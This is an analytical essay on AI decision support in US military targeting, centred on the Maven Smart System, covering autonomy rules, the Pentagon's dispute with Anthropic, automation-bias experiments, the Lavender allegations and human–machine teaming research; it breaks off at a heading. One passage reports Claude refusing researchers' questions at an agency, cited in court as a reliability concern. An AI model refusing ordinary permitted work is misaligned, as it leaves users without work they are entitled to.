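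On 5 October 2026, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, although people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use the week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Sankar said days later that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build an application choose its model, so two assistants in Maven may look alike but differ in what they get wrong or refuse to do.

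### Rules for weapons and software at rest

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) draws much the same distinction as Robert Work, between autonomy at rest, which includes planning and advisory software, and autonomy in motion, which includes robots and vehicles. Maven is almost entirely autonomy at rest. These categories describe where a system operates, not how much it decides, since a program on a server could choose every target in a campaign and a drone might only follow a route.

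US rules on military autonomy concentrate on weapons. The main one, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons.

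Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may flag possible targets to its operator, as long as the operator chooses which to attack. The directive would therefore cover a launcher detector built into a missile battery, but probably not the same detector in Maven, where it puts a box on an analyst's screen. This distinction makes some sense, because a box does no harm by itself. But an officer may order the battery to fire because of that box, and the line is harder to draw when one platform both finds the launcher and transmits the order.

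Congress has also focused on weapons. Its defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 act also states that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on systems that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. None of these measures limits the role of software in flagging a truck or ranking the weapons that could destroy it.

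### The dispute over Claude

For a time, Anthropic's contract set some limits that these rules did not, restricting the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked the company to remove those restrictions and permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. In March, the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries.

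On this account, the dispute wasn't about anything in the table of scores. A system in which a person orders every strike is not a fully autonomous weapon, and Claude could analyse patterns or rank options in Maven within Anthropic's terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has described those terms more broadly. He told CNBC in November that they also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on battlefield management would directly cover decision support. But such a ban is hard to reconcile with Claude's long use inside Maven, a battlefield management platform, and CSIS mentions only the two narrower restrictions.

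The courts have disagreed about the designations, partly because the Pentagon made them under two different statutes. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the second statute did not require hostile intent, and attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

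The Pentagon argued in part that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found this concern reasonable and cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says Anthropic later resolved such problems. Mirsky wants artificial teammates to be able to refuse, but in this case that ability counted against Claude.

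Both positions have merit. An officer might be glad of software that refused to strike a clinic, but can't plan an operation around software that may stop for reasons nobody foresaw. A guide dog's handler can predict fairly well when the dog will refuse, but a commander whose platform changes its language model during a war has much less basis for predicting when the software will.

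## Whether human review is a real check

Suppose that for a month an officer approves every strike the software recommends, including a few on water tankers that the software misidentified as rocket launchers. The system is formally at level 5, because no strike happens without the officer's approval. But the results would have been the same if the software had ordered the strikes itself, so a system's formal level can understate its influence on decisions.

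An officer who approves a long run of recommendations may still be checking each one. If the software is right 99% of the time, even a careful officer should reject only about one recommendation in 100. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, is a more useful measure. A unit can't calculate it from its record of approvals without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

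Both sides of the dispute need human reviewers to catch a high share of the software's errors. Those who call the software a tool rely on a person to make the decision, and those who call it a teammate expect teammates to notice each other's mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that US policy has neglected this kind of software because of a flawed assumption about the human role.

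### One operator and four drones

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested how the formal level of autonomy affects people's checking. They analysed results from 41 people, who each supervised four simulated drones searching for a safe route for a supply convoy. The drones photographed soldiers along the routes, and each soldier had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. In every five-minute mission, the drones flew past two of 26 targets without photographing them and mislabelled two of the 24 they did photograph. They were therefore about 92% reliable at each task, and the participants knew to expect about 90%.

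Everyone flew one mission in each of four conditions, in varying order. In the manual condition, the drone took the picture and the person chose the label. In the advice condition, the drone suggested a label, but the person still had to select one. In the consent condition, the drone selected the label in advance, and the person confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone's label took effect at once, and the person could change it afterwards.

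| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level on the ten-level scale | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route, of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People identified significantly more targets with consent or veto than in the other two conditions, by about four percentage points, or roughly one extra target per mission. They also reported less workload and stress. Consent and veto did about equally well on these measures. Advice saved almost no effort because people still looked at each picture and picked a label.

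People left more mislabels uncorrected as the drones did more of the labelling, and they left the most in the veto condition. In the advice and consent conditions, people found more of the targets the drones had missed than they did in the manual condition. In the veto condition they found fewer, even though they had less to do and more time to look.

Much of the veto condition's good score therefore came from the drones' own accuracy. Without human intervention, they would have gotten 22 of the 26 targets right, or about 85%. If the score counts all 26, an average of 88.5% means that people made up for only about one of the drones' four mistakes in each mission.

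Rebensky and colleagues preferred consent because it reduced workload about as much as veto did while keeping people involved enough to catch more errors. Participants also rated it the most effective. But the researchers go too far in claiming that consent did best on every measure of performance, including mislabels and routes. Nobody chose a wrong route with advice, and uncorrected mislabels began to rise before veto. Advice may be the stronger check for people who have time for it, and the researchers suggest that it might suit missile strikes, while consent might suit surveillance. The route choices can't settle which is the stronger check, because even the difference between four people choosing a wrong route and none doing so could easily be chance.

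The study was small, and more than half of the participants had never flown a drone. Only 17% had more than five hours' experience. Five minutes is too short for the boredom of a long shift to set in. The researchers also excluded six people as outliers because their trust or distrust was unusually high or low, and these may have included the people most likely to accept everything or to check everything. Ten of the 24 soldiers in the scenario were enemies, whereas an analyst searching a town for launchers may go through hundreds of harmless objects for every real launcher.

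It is unclear whether the participants felt the drones were teammates. Between 10% and 20% of them skipped the question about how well the team coordinated, and Rebensky and colleagues suspect that the drones may still have felt like tools.

### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A reviewer can show either, depending on the task.

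*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both overreliance on AI (automation bias) and excessive distrust of it (algorithm aversion). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then usually got a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

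People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfident beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits. But these figures count every change, including those from wrong to right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take the advice.

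Deference was much stronger in the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say from memory which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants, who had been warned that mistakes could kill children, then gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

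When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67.3% in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%, respectively. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants had committed to an answer before hearing from it. Automation bias therefore occurred even though participants decided first, which is often suggested as a way to prevent it when people review a machine's labels.

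In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues also varied how human the robot seemed, which made only a little difference. People reversed their answers 67.9% of the time for an expressive humanoid and 65.1% for a machine that only displayed text. Doubt seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, people who reversed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't.

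Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't resemble real targeting. Participants could check the robot only against a fading memory, whereas an analyst can zoom in on a truck or ask for a radar image. One might expect trained people with the evidence in front of them to do much better.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did badly when an AI's suggestions were wrong, even though they had both the training and the image. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. An analyst who has just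 seen a detector label ten launchers correctly is in much the same position when it labels a tanker as a launcher.

### Cadets and soldiers

The first experiments on military samples are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

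In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all rounds and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been well tested.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, but the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and no operation was under way.

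The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials and presents this as evidence of widespread algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high, because it counts anyone who didn't switch as having rejected the advice. The 516 trials for cadets are close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice, so they seem to include many rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed.

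Moral judgements may be easier to sway than identifications, because the reviewer has no picture to check them against. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. The cadets then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without an adviser, so some cadets might have changed their minds because they were asked again. But the cadets gave the robot's advice about as much weight as a person's, even though its data gave it no special authority on a moral question.

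The largest test with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. They showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) gives a co-author's account of what appears to be the same research. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

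This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because a reviewer can approve fewer strikes overall and still approve the wrong ones. More detail weakens the check if it makes reviewers more willing to approve wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The experiments could hardly reproduce weeks of approving targets in a war, with superiors asking for more. Shereshevsky calls for caution about a single study and for research into what makes people rely on AI more or less.

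### Lavender

The best-known allegation that human review failed concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) published the original investigation, *‘Lavender’*, in +972 Magazine. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the investigation drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the early weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes if that rate applied to all 37,000 people.

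According to an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024), the officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was male, and the army didn't require them to look at the raw intelligence or at why the software had picked someone. Such a check catches only one kind of mistake, and would have missed a case where Lavender confused a militant with a male neighbour.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In June 2024, it described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said being listed in it didn't by itself make anyone a lawful target. It said analysts had to independently investigate suggestions from another system, Habsora (also known as the Gospel), and get an authorised officer's approval. It has since repeated, in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, that trained people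 make the targeting decisions.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports. In a footnote citing the Washington Post, they call the claim that officers had only seconds "likely incorrect" and write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. But if commanders accepted lower confidence, more wrong names would have reached reviewers, and careful review would have mattered more.

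The official description of procedure and the officers' testimony could both be accurate if units skipped required steps. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would largely settle the question, but neither side has published any. If the testimony is right, the 20-second reviews were largely a choice about staffing and tempo, because the number of names didn't require them. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day could have given each of the 37,000 names five minutes in about 19 days. That is 15 times as long, though it might still be too little to decide whether someone is a combatant.

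### How many errors get through

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 people review them. Each person gets 50, which leaves 72 seconds for each recommendation, with no breaks. If 8% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 80 errors an hour, and if the reviewers catch half of them, 40 get through. In general,

seconds per recommendation = 3,600 × reviewers / recommendations per hour

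errors that get through per hour = recommendations per hour × share wrong × (1 − catch rate).

That adds up to 320 errors over an eight-hour shift, even though a person approved each one. Giving each recommendation three minutes instead of 72 seconds would take 50 reviewers.

More accurate software helps less if it makes reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut the share of wrong recommendations from 8% to 4%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from a half to a quarter. Then 30 errors an hour get through instead of 40. If the reviewers stop checking altogether, 40 get through, as many as before the improvement.

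The numbers in this example are invented. There seems to be no first-hand figure for how many recommendations users of the Maven Smart System review in an hour. The most often quoted comparison, repeated in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), is that a 20-person team using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It comes from Probasco's 2024 study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and compares staff numbers, not the speed or quality of review. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for a hundredfold saving in time, but they may have misread the hundredfold saving in people.

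According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *이스라엘 “AI로 이란 목표물 공습”···‘AI 전쟁’ 속 민간 피해 우려 목소리*, a South Korean report, US forces using Maven struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about 42 an hour, but people had already approved these strikes, perhaps days earlier. The figure leaves out the recommendations they rejected and the number of reviewers.

A unit could measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing cases with known answers into their queue. With 200 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within about seven percentage points. It would also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject. Someone who rejected half of all recommendations at random would catch half the errors, but would also reject 460 of the 920 correct recommendations each hour. The unit should run the test late in a shift as well as early. In *Dissociable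 effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people looking for undersea threats, tired participants grew more confident in their false alarms.

### What checking each target leaves out

Even if reviewers caught every error, they would be checking targets one at a time, and nobody has to decide whether the total is too high. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper problem than automation bias. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies have often shown restraint partly because they couldn't find more targets, and software removes that limit. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day in the 2021 Gaza operation.

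In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the harsher argument that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, individual approvals can help justify a campaign that no one would have approved as a whole.

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany have suggested stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. For example, a strike could be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or these strikes could be allowed only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians. The argument is theoretical, and nobody yet knows whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less if it had to find its targets without software.

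## Whether people and machine share an understanding of the situation

Catching wrong labels is only part of an analyst's job. If the software correctly labels a truck as a rocket launcher, the analyst still has to work out whether its crew has abandoned it, whether it threatens anyone and what it is likely to do next.

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. The National Academies committee uses Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. The table applies these levels to the truck, based on public descriptions of Maven's detector.

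| Level | Question about the truck | Image detector | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What is there, and where? | An outline, a label and a score | Sees the image, and perhaps radar and intercepted signals |
| Comprehending | Is it in use, and does it matter to the operation? | Nothing beyond the label | Can judge from other sources and from knowing the plan |
| Projecting | Will it fire, move or stay? | Nothing, because it processes each still separately | Can make an estimate, though it may be wrong |

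The boundary between perceiving and comprehending isn't sharp, since the label "launcher" already carries some meaning. Other software in the Maven Smart System also does more than the detector. For example, if it finds that the truck leaves town every evening, it helps someone predict where the truck will be tonight.

### What a team has to share

Members of a team don't all need to know the same things. The National Academies distinguish team situation awareness, in which each member knows what their own job requires, from shared situation awareness, in which members have the same understanding of what they need to know in common. A drone's pilot has to watch the fuel and the analyst doesn't, but both need to know the location of the truck they are tracking.

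Suppose an analyst and an officer both need to know four facts about a truck: its location, its type, whether it is in use and what stands next to it. If they hold the same belief about three of the four, one could say that they share 75% of what they should. But they could agree on all four and still be wrong if, for example, the software mislabels a water tanker and both accept the label. Agreement therefore has to be measured separately from accuracy.

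Common ground is the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people rely on when their work is interdependent. When an analyst types "the truck by the clinic" to an officer, the message works only if the officer knows which clinic the analyst means and the analyst can count on the officer knowing it. A shared mental model, which lasts longer, is a matching idea of how the equipment, the task and the team work, such as a common expectation that the detector will confuse tankers with launchers.

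Human teams also often fail to share an understanding of the situation. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) gives the example of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that friendly forces shot down in 1994, partly because of misunderstandings and poor communication. It would be unfair to expect perfect understanding from a machine when human teams don't have it.

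### A map, an explanation and a model of the user

A shared display shows everyone the same information. The Maven Smart System does this well, because an analyst and an officer in different headquarters can see the same yellow box on the same map. But one may interpret it as a wreck and the other as a threat, and the software that draws the map has no interpretation of its own. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report, says that a soldier's gun, helmet and map are not team members, partly because they have no shared understanding with the soldier. Shared cognition, as Peter Layton conceives it, would also require more than a common map.

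Researchers call it transparency when a machine explains its output. The detector might report that the truck's score was low because trees hid half the truck. This would help the analyst understand the detector, but it would not give the detector any more information about the analyst.

Machines that represent what people know and intend are much rarer. Joseph Lyons distinguished this ability from self-explanation in 2013. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews his work for the Australian defence department. Lyons wanted a robot to communicate its purpose, its current task, its reasoning and how it senses its surroundings. He also wanted it to keep track of who was responsible for what and whether its human partner was tired or distressed. A flagging system that kept track of people in this way might warn a supervisor that an analyst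 at the end of a long shift had begun to accept every box.

Such a representation matters because someone has to decide what information to pass on. According to *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019), team members share awareness by working out what information the others need and withholding the rest, so that nobody gets too much. This requires "intention awareness", which means including other people's intentions in one's understanding of the surroundings.

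Suppose the commander wants to get a convoy of ambulances through the town before dark. A bus broken down on the only bridge then matters more than an abandoned launcher on the far side of town. The detector can't take this into account. It works from object classes that somebody may have chosen months earlier for a different operation, and if buses aren't among them, it won't draw a box around the bus. It also has no information about who is in a vehicle or why they are travelling.

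Other military software already takes the aim of a mission into account. In the Air Force's IMPACT system, each "play" that an operator calls expresses that aim. If the operator changes part of the play, according to Lyons and colleagues, the software reassigns the drones in a way that keeps to the aim. IMPACT represents intent only narrowly, because the operator picks from plays that designers prepared and the software has no record of why. An analyst could similarly choose "protect the convoy" from a menu, and the software could reorder the flags to match. The detector lacks this information because of how it was designed, and engineers could change that.

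### The vehicle near Barisha

A 2019 strike in Syria may show what can happen when software finds something that nobody understands. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars that is mostly about Somalia, opens with the strike. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press.

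Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected the labourers' vehicle, which people had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

The US military ultimately rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book, so the claim that software found the vehicle depends on one journalist's reporting.

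If that reporting is right, the detector worked as intended and picked up a vehicle that people had missed. But the detection didn't show whether the people inside were fighters or labourers. Someone had to judge that at night, during a raid, while most of the cameras were pointing elsewhere. Without the software, the men might have driven on unseen. Each extra detection gives people something else to interpret, and it can do harm if they have neither the time nor the information to do so properly.

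The case can't establish much more than that. There is no public record of what label or score the software gave the vehicle, what else the commander knew, or how long the decision took. The commander may have relied on the detection alone or had other reasons to think the vehicle was a threat. A single strike also can't show how often a detection alerts troops to civilians and so prevents an attack.

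### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

In the best-known experiments on shared awareness between people and software, a program took one of the three positions in a simulated drone crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives the full account, and *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal article on the results. The crew had to photograph targets and communicated only by typed messages. For each target, the navigator told the pilot where to go, the pilot and the photographer agreed on a speed and altitude, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

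Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In ten crews, the pilot was a program based on ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. In another ten, the pilot was a student as new to the task as the other two members. In the last ten, the pilot was a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. In the first three rows of the table, higher scores are better. The last two rows show average message counts.

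| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with a synthetic pilot and crews with a novice did not differ significantly in their mission scores, though with ten crews of each kind the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Only the crews with an expert improved with practice, while those with a synthetic pilot got worse between the first mission and the last.

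The program flew well with simple software partners, averaging 889 points over 120 test runs, more than the human novices scored in the experiment. With human partners it averaged 608. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, since the program stopped responding in four missions and the researchers had to estimate those scores. But the size of the drop suggests that the ability to fly well is quite different from the ability to do so with human partners.

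Crews with the synthetic pilot sent the fewest unrequested updates and repeated their requests most often. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews "pulled" information out of each other more than they "pushed" it. Their counts only partly support this, because the same crews also asked about each other's status less often than the others did (5.5 times in the first mission, compared with 14.2 for crews with a novice and 17.9 for crews with an expert). They seem to have both pushed and pulled less information. Status questions became less frequent over time only in the all-human crews, probably because people learned what the others needed.

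Some of this may reflect what people expected of a machine rather than what the program could do. In an earlier experiment for the same project, the researchers told half the crews that their human pilot was synthetic. The other two members of those crews gave more suggestions and liked the pilot more than their counterparts in crews who knew the pilot was human.

To measure the crews' awareness of the situation, the researchers introduced surprises, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of successfully dealing with a surprise were about four times as high for crews with an expert as for crews with a novice, and about seven times as high as for crews with the synthetic pilot. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, attributes the lower awareness scores of human-machine teams to software that doesn't anticipate what its partners need, especially when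 something unexpected happens. It treats this as a difference between human-machine and human-only teams, but in this experiment crews with the synthetic pilot did not do significantly worse than crews with a novice.

The instructions to participants show how much work people had to do to establish common ground with the program. If the navigator named the next waypoint and the photographer then asked the pilot to climb for a picture of the current one, the program might apply the new altitude to the wrong waypoint. It would probably also not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". The researchers therefore gave people model sentences to follow and told them to put everything about a waypoint into one message.

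Today's language models would have little trouble with the spelling, and probably not much with the altitude. An experiment on an older program can't show whether they would tell the photographer about a delay before being asked. But the expert pilots' success is encouraging for building machine teammates, because the pilots helped their crews by following a script. Software could do much of the same, at least in a task as regular as this one.

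### When a machine explains itself

Most experiments on transparency test whether people use a machine better when they can see its reasoning. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had people direct several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that proposed a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant used three versions of the interface, which gave different amounts of information about the plans, including the agent's reasoning and uncertainty.

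In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because its data left out something relevant, such as the commander's intent. When the agent was more transparent, people performed better and trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. The explanations presumably helped them see what the agent had left out. Understanding improved only on the human side, because the agent still had no information about the commander's intent.

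Bhaskara reviewed five early studies and found that performance generally improved when people could see an agent's reasoning, but that additional information made it worse in some of the studies. Only one of the five measured situation awareness, which improved when the agent showed its reasoning and predictions, but not when the agent also showed how uncertain it was.

More recent work finds larger benefits from transparency and a clearer risk. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study, summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, improved people's situation awareness and made them depend more on the automation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, similarly write that transparency usually makes people's use of automation more accurate but can bias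 them towards agreeing with it. This bias is harmless when the machine is right, but a good explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. They had 142 students choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 120 missions, based on speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The students got a recommendation for half of the missions. Some also saw how the system had scored each vehicle, and others saw both the scores and the calculation behind them. The system sometimes left out a relevant factor, such as traffic, or miscalculated its effect.

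Recommendations made the students' choices faster and more accurate. The extra information significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. But students who had a recommendation were worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. Similarly, an officer with a ranked list of weapons might choose well on most days but be less likely to notice when the ranking did not account for a clinic.

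*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI. It concludes that these teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI, adjust how much they delegate to it, and get explanations that help them judge when to rely on it but don't add to their workload. It also cites an earlier review that found weaker shared cognition in teams with an AI member than in all-human teams. The 2026 review did not grade the quality of the individual studies, so its conclusions are more useful for guiding design than for estimating how much each feature helps.

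### What language models change

Language models let people tell the software what they are trying to do. An analyst can type "Which vehicles could block the ambulances before dark?" and the model can take the convoy into account for the rest of the conversation. The platform may also process the commander's written order. Maven may therefore now contain information about the purpose of an operation, which the detector has never had.

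In 2022 the National Academies committee judged that AI fell well short of being an effective teammate. It drew on the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus, who thinks a machine teammate needs to understand ordinary language, share a focus with people and model their intentions. Language models now meet some of these conditions.

However, a purpose typed into a chat window affects only the software that receives it. Public accounts of Maven don't describe any way for a typed purpose to change what the detector looks for. If it can't, an analyst who mentions the convoy will get a more useful answer about vehicles the detector has already boxed, but no help with a bus it hasn't. The model also has no direct access to what the analyst has noticed, forgotten or misunderstood, unless the analyst types it or the platform otherwise records it.

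In a 2024 note for the UK Ministry of Defence, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle write that current AI cannot "understand" as humans do, and that until there is artificial general intelligence, machines will be able to acquire knowledge but not understand it. They draw on Robert Pepperell, who argues that humanlike understanding requires consciousness, and on other researchers who warn that learning machines only deceive people into thinking that they understand. The government published the note unedited as background for a later concept paper, so it isn't formal doctrine.

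Yet Walker and Smeddle also call the growing use of human-machine teaming in decision-making "inevitable, necessary, and desirable", so they evidently don't think teaming requires a machine that understands. Their point about consciousness may be correct, but an army can't use it to judge whether a particular system will pass on the right information. The expert pilots' crews did well because people got information when they needed it, and a script was enough to achieve that.

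A unit could test a system for the same ability. It could give the software the written order about the ambulances, ask only for a summary of the area, and check whether the summary mentions the bus on the bridge and leaves out the abandoned launcher. It could then change the order and see whether the summary changes too. Software that did this reliably would share awareness with its users in the way that matters most for their work, whether or not it was conscious. Software that mentioned the bus only when somebody asked about the bridge would just be supplying facts on request.

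The test should also include cases in which an important fact is missing from the data. Walker and Smeddle point out that people can use what they know to form some idea of what might be missing, which is harder for machines, and that an enemy may have hidden the information. Language models also sometimes make up an answer. For a vehicle like the one near Barisha, the most useful information the software could give a commander might be that none of its sources identify the people inside.

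## Whether people and machine adjust to each other

An analyst who has rejected fifty of a detector's boxes around water tankers will check the next one more carefully. The detector may change too, depending on who can change it and how quickly. Developers can retrain it and release a new version, or troops can retrain it during an operation. Some software also alters its behaviour during use.

| Who makes the change | When | Known cases |
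|---|---|---|
| Developers | Between versions, from one night to about 90 days apart | Maven's image detectors |
| Troops | During an operation | An early Maven feature and a prototype from 2025 |
| The software itself | During a task | Language models in the Maven Smart System, within one conversation |

There is no public sign that Maven's detector changes its own behaviour during use. The platform's language models do so only within a conversation, where a user's earlier messages affect later answers without retraining the models. Thomas (2026) reports in *Synthetic and federated training* that armed forces are increasingly considering drones that learn on the battlefield in real time.

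### From an analyst's correction to a new detector

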